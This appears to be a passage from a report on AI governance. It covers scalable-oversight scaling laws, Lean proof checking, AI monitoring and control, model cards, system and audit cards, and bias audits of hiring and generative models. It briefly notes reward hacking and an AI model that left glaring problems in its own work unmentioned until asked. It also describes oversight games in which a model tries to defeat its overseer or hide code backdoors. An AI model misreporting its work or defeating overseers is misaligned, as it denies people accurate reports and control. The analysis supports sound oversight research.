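None of these experiments shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They gave the players Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

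P = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With equal ratings, each side has a one in two chance of winning. With a gap of 400 points, the lower-rated side's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's general rating from its rating in a particular game. They take general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI replies. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with its general rating, and levels off when further general ability no longer helps. Each model has separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, because it may improve faster at one role than the other.

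They also assume that oversight can happen in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every stage must succeed, so the chances multiply, and adding stages helps only when the game already favours the overseer. In an even game where skill rises point for point with general ability, closing a 400-point gap in one stage succeeds 9% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point head start, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and two stages succeed 58% of the time.

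Engels and colleagues measured how models performed in four games and used the results to estimate the success rate for a 400-point gap in general rating, with the best number of stages for each game:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify the one secret opponent | 13.5% |
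| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story, which another model narrates | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, 51.7%, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. The judge therefore added almost nothing at this gap. In the other three games, random play almost never wins. The estimates for all four games fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

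The games differ partly in who benefits from greater ability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but did no better as debaters, probably because each faced an equally good opponent. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the overseen side improved much faster. In Wargames, the trend was as favourable as in debate, but overseers still did worst, so the overseen side must have begun well ahead. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should give the overseer an initial advantage and reward the overseer's ability more than the opponent's.

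Recchia and colleagues doubt that even the encouraging trend in debate is good evidence about judging. The questions were equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

The percentages are most useful for comparing tasks. Researchers told the models to play roles in games much simpler than real oversight, and the estimates extend straight lines beyond the data. Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as what models can do. Despite these limits, the risk of failure still accumulates with repetition. If oversight has a 1% chance of failing each time, the chance that it has never failed drops below half after 69 rounds. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention American aviation rules, which require fewer than one death per 100,000 flight hours.

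### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a very weak checker can be enough. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by a model it had not made public, many with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. The program doesn't need to understand the mathematics, so it makes no difference whether a student or a superhuman system wrote the proof.

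A proof checker checks a proof only against the statement someone typed in, which can differ from the one they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which have no negatives. An author who forgets this may prove something true that isn't the theorem in the paper. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them and the proof is correct but worthless. A mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This usually takes much less work than following the proof, but it becomes harder when the statement depends on many new definitions.

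A Lean proof also can't show that a result is new or important, and it covers only what somebody has written in Lean. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

Outside mathematics, people rarely agree on a statement precise enough to prove. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training models by checking each step of their reasoning works best where every step has a verifiable answer, as in mathematics. Steps in open-ended work by AI agents often have no such answer. According to Transformer, alignment research also lacks clear correct answers to check. That is a problem for the plan in OpenAI's Superalignment announcement to have AI systems do this research.

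### Checking by AI in practice

Companies already use AI systems to check other AI systems. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to watch for misuse and to monitor other models' written reasoning before late 2025. But AI systems can also fail to report problems in their own work. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its work that it had not mentioned, although it identified them immediately when asked.

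These uses are less ambitious than the methods in the experiments. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Another approach, AI control, uses safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. Developers are starting to apply it to running AI agents, but nobody has yet produced a safety case showing that it would be enough for a powerful, possibly misaligned model. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, conceded in January 2026 that the field was still working "on 'easy mode'" because its models were not really superhuman.

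### Which of the tools' judgements are easy to check

Impact ratios are among the easy cases in AI ethics governance because a judge can check them by counting. Gender Shades was almost as easy to check because the correct answers were known. As with a Lean proof, checking the calculation doesn't settle whether it answers the right question, so someone still has to decide whether the ratio is a good measure of unfairness in a particular job.

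Claimants and workers often have information that the system lacks. The benefits claimant knows her income, and the locomotive repairers knew their workshop. Bowman and colleagues' participants probably did well for a similar reason, though their advantage was general knowledge. Models acquire general knowledge with more training, but training on more text won't give them one claimant's earnings from last month.

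The official who hears the claimant's appeal is in a weaker position because he knows what the system decided and may expect it to be right. Forming his own view first might not be enough, since Recchia and colleagues' participants did that on every question and still moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. Giving him a written case for each side is more promising, because the first study found some benefit from this when the AI was wrong.

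Using model cards and datasheets involves both easy and hard judgements. A buyer can rerun a test with known answers and see whether the error rates match those on the card. It is much harder to judge whether those rates are tolerable for a use the developer never tested.

Impact assessments are the governance tools most like pension advice, because they are forecasts. Another expert can look for gaps in the assessor's prediction, or argue the opposite case as in a debate, but no one can check the prediction against the outcome until the system is in use.

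## Can model cards and datasheets document a general-purpose model?

Someone choosing a smile detector can check its model card to see whether the developers built it for her purpose. The developers of a large language model can't offer the same check, because customers will use the model in ways that nobody listed. This weakens some sections of the card much more than others.

### The card's sections without a fixed task

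The first section of a model card, model details, still works for a general-purpose model. A developer can state the model's version, release date, architecture and licence as easily as those of a smile detector.

Intended use is harder to document. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define it as broadly or narrowly as they liked, so "labelling images" would be an acceptable entry, and presumably so would "general text tasks". But later sections of the model card depend on this one. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that developers have to examine the intended use to work out which groups of people to compare, and that the metrics should reflect the model's likely effects on the world. A developer who doesn't know whether customers will use a model to mark essays or to draft hospital discharge letters has little basis for choosing the groups or the metrics.

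The "out-of-scope use" entry in a model card changes its meaning when the model is general-purpose. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples, a model for black-and-white images only, reports a technical limit and points to another model for colour. A large language model will produce some answer to almost any request, so developers instead tend to list the uses they forbid, often in a separate acceptable use policy. Someone who wants to know whether the model is good enough at tax advice learns at most whether the developer allows that use.

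Even as a prohibition, the entry may have little force. Most developers of popular downloadable models choose permissive open-source licences. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such licences leave no room for restrictions on use. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its Qwen models under the Apache licence, which gives users broad and unconditional rights. It also has a usage policy for these models, but their cards don't mention it.

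Results by group were central to the original proposal, and for a general-purpose model the numbers quickly become unmanageable. Suppose a developer picks 20 tasks, 50 languages and 10 groups of people, and runs 200 prompts for each combination:

20 tasks × 50 languages × 10 groups × 200 prompts = 2,000,000 responses

That covers one version of the model. Gender Shades needed 1,270 photographs, whereas this evaluation would need two million responses. Generating them is easy enough, but having people judge them at a minute each would take about 33,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 17 people.

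The developer would end up with 10,000 error rates for a card that should fill one or two pages, and each rate would be rough. If the model's true error rate for some combination is 10%, a sample of 200 will give a figure between about 6% and 14% in 95% of cases. Around 500 of the 10,000 figures would therefore be off by more than that kind of margin, and nobody could tell which. Reporting results for combinations of groups would multiply the number of rates and the cost again. The developer can reduce the cost by testing fewer tasks and languages, but then a reader whose task or language is missing learns nothing about it. Having another model grade the responses is also cheaper, but it brings back the problem of weak judges.

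The limitations section of a model card tends to become vague when the model is general-purpose. The smile detector's developers could report a specific weakness with older men. Chae and colleagues complain that cards for general-purpose models often rely on disclaimers instead, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", which is true of nearly every language model. A useful entry would name the test, the conditions and the failures.

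### Datasheets for data from the web

Gebru and colleagues filled in two example datasheets, one for a collection of face photographs and one for a collection of film reviews. The training data for a large language model can include billions of web pages.

Some datasheet questions are no harder to answer for a dataset of that size. A developer knows, or could have recorded, which software collected the pages, over what period, and what it filtered out. The questions about consent also have short answers, because the people who appear in automatically collected pages usually don't know about the collection and haven't agreed to it.

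Other questions, such as whether the data include confidential or offensive material or whether a reader could identify individuals, require someone to know what the data contain. A person who looked at a billion pages for one second each would need 95 years of eight-hour days. Developers can instead run software over the data and report estimates, such as the share of text in each language, but readers then don't get a description by someone who has looked through the data.

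The datasheet questions fit text written by other AI models less well. The closest question is about data derived from other data, such as software's guesses about a person's age. A developer could truthfully answer that another company's model wrote part of the dataset, but would probably not know what that model was trained on.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests what a datasheet for this kind of data might look like. It scores AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, 20 of which concern data. One set covers the five largest sources of each type of data, including public, licensed and synthetic data. Others cover the dataset's size and its mix of languages and subjects. A company can answer most of these from its own records, however large the dataset.

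Most companies disclose little about their training data, which is among the topics on which Wan and colleagues found them most opaque. They have reasons to withhold these details, which can help competitors and people suing for copyright infringement. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

### What developers publish now

Many developers who share models document them briefly or not at all. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing them. Only 67% had a model card, and the median card was 238 words long.

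Popular models are better documented. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card, 85% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had safety information, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

The safety figure is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety keywords based on a NIST risk framework. Their keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include any word beginning with "capabilit", and those for information security include "availability" and "integrity". A card that describes a model's coding capabilities could therefore count as addressing weapons.

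Chae and colleagues measured the depth of each card's documentation by counting keywords. A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in depth. Cards mostly resembled other cards from the same developer, and Meta and Google used more of the safety vocabulary than Qwen's developers did. Since wide use doesn't seem to push developers to write better cards, they want a minimum standard that applies regardless of a model's popularity.

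Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face model cards by topic. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing needs, while about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes models hard to compare.

Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models vote on how completely the public documents for 50 models covered a weighted list of topics. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, or 200 in all, and the documents lost 148 of them. The scoring cost less than $3 in total, so checking documents for completeness is now cheap, but it doesn't show whether what they say is true.

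The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of what the large companies disclose:

| Edition | Companies | Average score (out of 100) | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; the index team's own search for the other six |

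*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still describes the index as being in its third edition.

The fall from 58 to about 41 overstates the change, because the 2025 team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published the computation, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 and left them out in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Mistral's fell by 37 points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

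The gap between companies has grown too. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported scores from 12 to 54 in 2023. In 2025 they ranged from 14 to 95, with the top score going to IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

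Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Having many uses doesn't make a model's size or architecture harder to report, so generality can't explain the omission. Mitchell and colleagues had partly allowed for such omissions, since they did not want this section of the model card to force companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

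xAI shows how much the result depends on the questions. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best documented developers, at around 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their points to safety tests and critical risks. Wan and colleagues gave more room to how a company makes its model and what happens after release. A company can publish a lot about how it tested a model and very little about how it made it.

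### System cards

Laboratories publish most of that testing in system cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the whole product, not only the model inside it. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users how systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds rank posts, but OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for the long technical reports that accompany their frontier models. Google and Microsoft publish similar reports under other names.

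Mamirov and colleagues reviewed what several such documents covered in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card described attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave, biological and cybersecurity risks, tests for deception and flattery, and protections in the system around the model. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act on its own, research into its internal workings, an assessment of its welfare, and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly.

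Little of this would fit on a two-page card, and some of it describes the product rather than the model. The same model could be acceptable in a product with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but dangerous without that filter.

System cards share the gaps that the index found. Wan and colleagues write that companies test their flagship models extensively but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its test questions, so a reader can't rule out that a high score came from memorized answers. Even a long list of tests doesn't give a hospital the error rate for its own discharge letters.

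System cards can also go out of date. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update a model's documents after major changes to the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a card that the developer would keep adding to while the system was in use. It would list each safety flaw found and fixed, with an identification number like those already given to security flaws in ordinary software.

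### The EU's form and the safety card

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to the businesses that build products on them. Providers can meet this duty by following a code of practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. According to Chae and colleagues, the form covers the training data and its sources, the model's capabilities and limits, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions. Its main readers are businesses with a particular product in mind, so they can make some of the judgements about use that the developer can't.

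The duty generally doesn't apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The exemption may therefore cover many of the models that people download from Hugging Face. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code were slightly more transparent than others, mostly on post-release matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

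People keep changing downloadable models, and neither the original card nor the form was designed for that. Laufer and colleagues counted 146 models descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, over five generations, but IBM's card describes only Granite 3.1 itself. In later generations of such model families, cards tend to be shorter, and more of their text comes from templates. Licences also tend to become more permissive, sometimes in breach of the original terms, and a ban on certain uses can disappear.

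Chae and colleagues designed a "safety card" on which developers record the model they started from and any model that influenced theirs indirectly, by writing training examples for it or rating its answers. Developers can tick "unknown" for the source of synthetic data. The card includes a notice that the safety results apply only to that release and that anyone who modifies the model should test it again. Benchmark scores are optional, but Chae and colleagues strongly recommend recording ancestry, because a developer's model may have learned when to refuse or comply from a system the developer can't inspect.

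### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes documenting the test instead of the model. An audit card records who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It also records when the result expires, for instance after substantial retraining or a change in how people use the system.

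Researchers scored 20 reports on tests of frontier models, from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 to 2 points for disclosure, not quality. A report could therefore earn full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Disclosure of what the auditors tested averaged 1.25 and of how they tested it 1.15, but disclosure of access and resources averaged only 0.35. The lowest score, 0.15, was for who chose and paid the auditors. On this measure, readers could usually find out roughly what the test was, but rarely whether the testers had been free to find a problem.

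An audit card suits general-purpose models because a test has a fixed purpose even when the model doesn't. The auditors can state exactly what they did, whatever other uses the model might have, but the card doesn't cover anything they didn't test.

### Cards written by language models

If developers won't write documentation, software might do it for them. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested this on 48 Hugging Face models. They first had a language model rearrange the existing cards into Mitchell and colleagues' format, which lost a median of only 4.5% of the information. Then they had it write new cards from the files and papers that came with each model. Of the 48 new cards, 26 were entirely correct, and at least half of the other 22 had no more than one faulty section.

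The language model did worse on caveats and recommendations, which call for judgement. It also depended heavily on having a research paper to draw on. Toma and colleagues chose models with cards of at least 1,000 words from among the thousand most popular. Models with no card are likely to have fewer supporting documents, so the method would probably work least well on the models for which it would be most useful.

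Automation also removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from the people writing datasheets. A generated card can help a reader find the licence or the architecture, but it won't make a developer reconsider a dataset, and it can't include decisions that nobody wrote down.

### Which parts last

The best argument for keeping model cards and datasheets is that much of their content records what people did. Developers know who trained a model, on what data and with how much computation, which earlier models they used, and which uses they decided to support. These facts are no harder to state when the model outperforms every human at mathematics, and an auditor could check them against contracts and computer logs.

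Claims about a model's behaviour, such as its error rates, known failures and safe uses, can stop being true when the developer updates the model, a customer trains it further, or someone connects it to new tools. Even at release, they may not hold in other settings. Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between developers' performance claims and results in independent use.

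A dated test result remains true as a record. If a version failed a test 12% of the time in March, an update in June doesn't change that. But it is a mistake to read the result as a forecast. Expiry conditions like those on an audit card would guard against this, as long as someone notices when a condition applies.

The record of decisions is easier to keep than to use, though. A regulator who knows that a company trained its model on web pages and another model's output still doesn't know whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Such records are most valuable after someone finds a fault. Gebru and colleagues compare biased data to a faulty capacitor, whose effects can spread through a whole circuit. If a popular model turns out to have a flaw, records of what other models were built from would show which of them might have inherited it.

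This record may also become harder to keep. The more developers train on text from other companies' models, the more often they will have to tick "unknown". And if AI systems choose and filter more of the data, there may be no person who made a given decision and can explain it.

The behavioural sections are more useful to a business that uses a general-purpose model for one job. A hospital that uses one only for discharge letters has a specific intended use, so it can decide which patients to compare and which errors matter. Sidhpurwala and colleagues think the people who build such products are well placed to document them. But the hospital's model card will soon be wrong if the developer changes the model without telling the hospital.

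## Do bias audits built for classifiers work on generative models?

A classifier sorts people or things into categories, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject. Suppose an employer uses one on 440 job applicants, and it selects 60 of the 200 people in group A and 48 of the 240 in group B:

- selection rate for group A = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- selection rate for group B = 48 ÷ 240 = 20%
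- impact ratio = 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. The classifier would have had to select ten more people from group B to get above 0.8.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap arose by chance. Chance is unlikely here, because a classifier that treated both groups alike would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants, say 6 selected out of 20 against 5 out of 24, the ratio would be almost the same (0.69), but chance could easily explain the gap.

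To audit a classifier for bias, an auditor needs to know who applied, each applicant's group and who was selected, but not how the classifier works or even whether it chose the right people. A generative model, which produces text or images, often has no applicants or selections to count.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires this calculation from employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, they can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer posts a summary online and tells candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.67 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although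 rejected applicants' lawyers can also see the figure.

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person. Companies largely decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. The law may not cover a manager who reads an AI-written summary of each résumé and then makes up her own mind, even if the summaries steer her decisions.

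The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

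Nobody has confirmed the 17 possible violations, because the department declined to investigate them fully. The department said there was no evidence of widespread violations, but it relies mostly on complaints to find them, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. All 32 companies in the review had published an audit, so it couldn't show how many employers ignored the law altogether.

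The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints.

### The federal position in late 2026

Federal law doesn't require bias audits, but it gives employers a reason to care about the results. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice can be illegal because of its effects, known as disparate impact, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that discriminates less.

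The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this rule. In June 2026 a Justice Department opinion concluded that the 1978 guidelines conflict with Title VII. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw much of its version of the guidelines. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the withdrawn parts will probably include the advice on identifying disparities. The EEOC had planned to finalize the withdrawal in November and have it take effect in January 2027.

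Title VII hasn't changed, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026), the EEOC will probably keep issuing letters that allow these suits while declining to pursue such cases itself. Agencies also still want the statistics because, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), they now use a large unexplained gap between groups as evidence of intentional discrimination.

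A separate EEOC proposal, which matters more to auditors, would end the requirement that employers keep hiring data by race, sex and ethnicity. Some state and local requirements would remain, but elsewhere auditors might have no record of the groups they need to compare.

### Résumé summaries

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes four small experiments that show how a generative model could pass a bias test and still discriminate. The experiments were meant as illustrations, not realistic simulations.

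Zollo and colleagues ran one experiment on the case where a manager reads summaries of résumés. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social work job, without names, then made four copies of each and gave each copy a name typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic people. Five small language models summarised all the copies. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, because a summary isn't right or wrong in the way a yes or no can be. A larger model wrote the reference summaries.

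All five models seemed fair on this measure, with scores for the racial groups within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a company might have chosen it and reported that it treated everyone alike. Zollo and colleagues then had another language model act as the hiring manager and decide whom to interview. That model picked white applicants at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic applicants with identical résumés when it used Llama-2-7B's summaries. The largest gap was under 2% when it used Gemma-2-2B's summaries.

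When Llama-2-7B summarised the résumés without names and the names were added afterwards, the simulated manager's choices were much less biased. This suggests that the bias came mostly from the summaries rather than from the manager.

The model with the largest gaps was Qwen-2. Here is how it treated one résumé under two names:

| | John Harris | Diego Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference summary (ROUGE) | 0.33 | 0.42 |
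| Positive tone | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 |
| Simulated manager's decision | Interview | No interview |

The standard measure gave the losing summary the higher score. Zollo and colleagues suggest measuring qualities that matter for the particular job, such as tone, length and words that suggest reliability or emotional intelligence. Gemma-2-2B was fairer on all of these. But Zollo and colleagues checked the measures against the interview gaps of the same few models, which doesn't show that an auditor could pick the right measures in advance.

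The 5% gap is also hard to relate to the four-fifths guideline. If it means five percentage points, the impact ratio would be 0.9 when the manager interviews half of the white applicants and 0.75 when it's a fifth.

### Test questions, conversations and settings

The other three experiments involved toxic text and sexualised images. In these, an auditor can count how often the model produces offensive output, but the count depends heavily on the test.

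Developers often look for bias by red teaming, or trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. To save money, they have another language model write the provocations. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 question templates each, such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?", and put the questions to four chatbots with "women" as the group. Across all seven sets, Llama3-8B seemed the easiest to provoke into abuse. But a developer who had used only Mistral-7B's questions would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the least biased of the four.

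They then tested whether earlier conversation makes a difference. They put one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or medicine before each provocation, which this time concerned gay people. Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the provocation came alone, but it was consistently worse when the provocation followed other exchanges.

In one experiment, researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women. Users can adjust its "guidance scale", and higher values produce less novel images. At a setting of 3, software that rates images for sexual content gave all four groups similar scores. At 7 and above, it scored the pictures of Latina women far higher than the others. An audit at the lower setting would have missed this disparity, and users who change the setting may not know that it affects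 anything but style.

A developer who wants a good result can therefore look for a test that gives one. Zollo and colleagues call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, and note that it can happen by accident. They recommend that developers run several kinds of red teaming together and publish their code and prompts so others can repeat the tests.

The government has revoked one of the policies this work was meant to help with, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order told federal agencies to assess discrimination in AI systems, but Zollo and colleagues complained that it didn't explain how.

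### Changing who asks

An auditor can also hold a request constant and change only the identity of the person making it. In a 2003 field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared how employers treated applicants with names like Emily and Greg and applicants with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Zollo and colleagues borrowed this design for their résumés.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) audited career advice from GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. They sent each of 30 requests to both models eight times, changing an opening line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" to cover every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any request, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found no difference between the groups.

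The researchers then used software to measure the tone of the answers. For hedging, they counted words and phrases such as "might" and "it depends". GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (0.73 against 0.40 hedging terms per 100 words). The effect size was 0.50, conventionally considered medium (p = 0.012). Llama's answers were less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men, with an effect size of 0.39 (p = 0.047).

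These effects are small. The answers were about 150 words long, so the hedging gap comes to roughly one extra "might" in every two answers. Nobody tested whether readers noticed the gap or acted differently because of it.

These gaps may not be real effects either. The eight identities form 28 pairs, so checking two models for tone and hedging takes 112 comparisons. Chance alone would typically produce five or six results with a p-value below 0.05. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues list the eight largest gaps, and only three of those have p-values that low. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and they describe the study as exploratory. They also collected only one answer per model for each version of a request, although a model can word its answer differently each time.

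People who want career advice rarely state their age, sex and immigration status up front. A chatbot is more likely to infer these details from a name, a turn of phrase or earlier conversations. It could react more or less strongly to those hints than to a label, and the study can't show which. The Gemma experiment is a reason for caution, since the ranking of the two models reversed when some conversation came before the question. But that conversation was artificial, because real users don't usually send a provocative message after five mathematics problems.

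### Auditing the decision

The impact ratio becomes usable again wherever a generative model leads to a decision. An employer that uses AI summaries can count whom its managers interview, by group, without scoring the summaries. These counts wouldn't show whether the summaries caused a gap, because real applicants differ in more than their names. To find out, the employer could give its managers the same résumés under different names.

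An auditor needs about 1,250 decisions for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the interview rate from 30% to 25%. Comparing copies of the same résumé reduces that number somewhat, but few employers could ask managers to make thousands of decisions for a test.

Some companies use language models directly as classifiers, for example to flag toxic comments or screen applicants. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, show how to audit these with nothing but questions and answers. Instead of dividing one group's rate by the other's, they subtract:

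disparity = (yes answers for group A ÷ questions about group A) − (yes answers for group B ÷ questions about group B)

An auditor needs many realistic questions to ask the model, but not its code or training data. Hospitals and employers hold the best questions, though privacy law limits what they can share. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors who each had a small collection of online comments. When the collections were alike, nearly all the auditors' estimates fell within a range 0.14 wide. When the collections were very different, the range grew to 1.81, out of a possible 2, and many auditors found a disparity in the wrong direction.

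Averaging such estimates doesn't help, as two imaginary employers with the same screening tool can show:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Employer 2 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Both together | 42 of 100 (42%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |

Each employer would report that women do slightly better than men, but a combined audit would find an impact ratio of 0.55 against women, because most women applied to the employer that selected few people. This is Simpson's paradox. Biswas and colleagues have the auditors add up their counts, which gives the combined figure. Whether that figure is right depends on what the auditor wants to know, and it is wrong for a regulator asking whether employer 2 discriminates.

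Sharing counts creates another problem, because an auditor who secretly works for the developer can make them up. In the simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make a clearly biased model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore have the auditors report in rounds and give less weight to anyone whose numbers don't fit their own earlier reports. In their tests, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Biswas and colleagues assume that the developer can't tell an auditor's questions from a customer's.

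### Disclosure as a fairness measure

Much of what people do with chatbots, such as asking for career advice or help with homework, doesn't lead to a decision that anyone records. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that it makes no sense to prescribe an outcome for general-purpose models, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because what counts as fair depends on the setting, which the developer doesn't know. They would instead require companies to collect and publish information.

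Raman and colleagues divide the work on fairness between two kinds of company. Providers, which make a model available to others, would disclose whom they supply and study how their choices in building the model affect fairness later on. They wouldn't have to guarantee fairness by cleaning up the training data, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how that data affects the model's fairness. Deployers, which build the model into a product or use it in their own work, would disclose information about their users and how the product adapts to each of them, and would test the product for bias where people use it.

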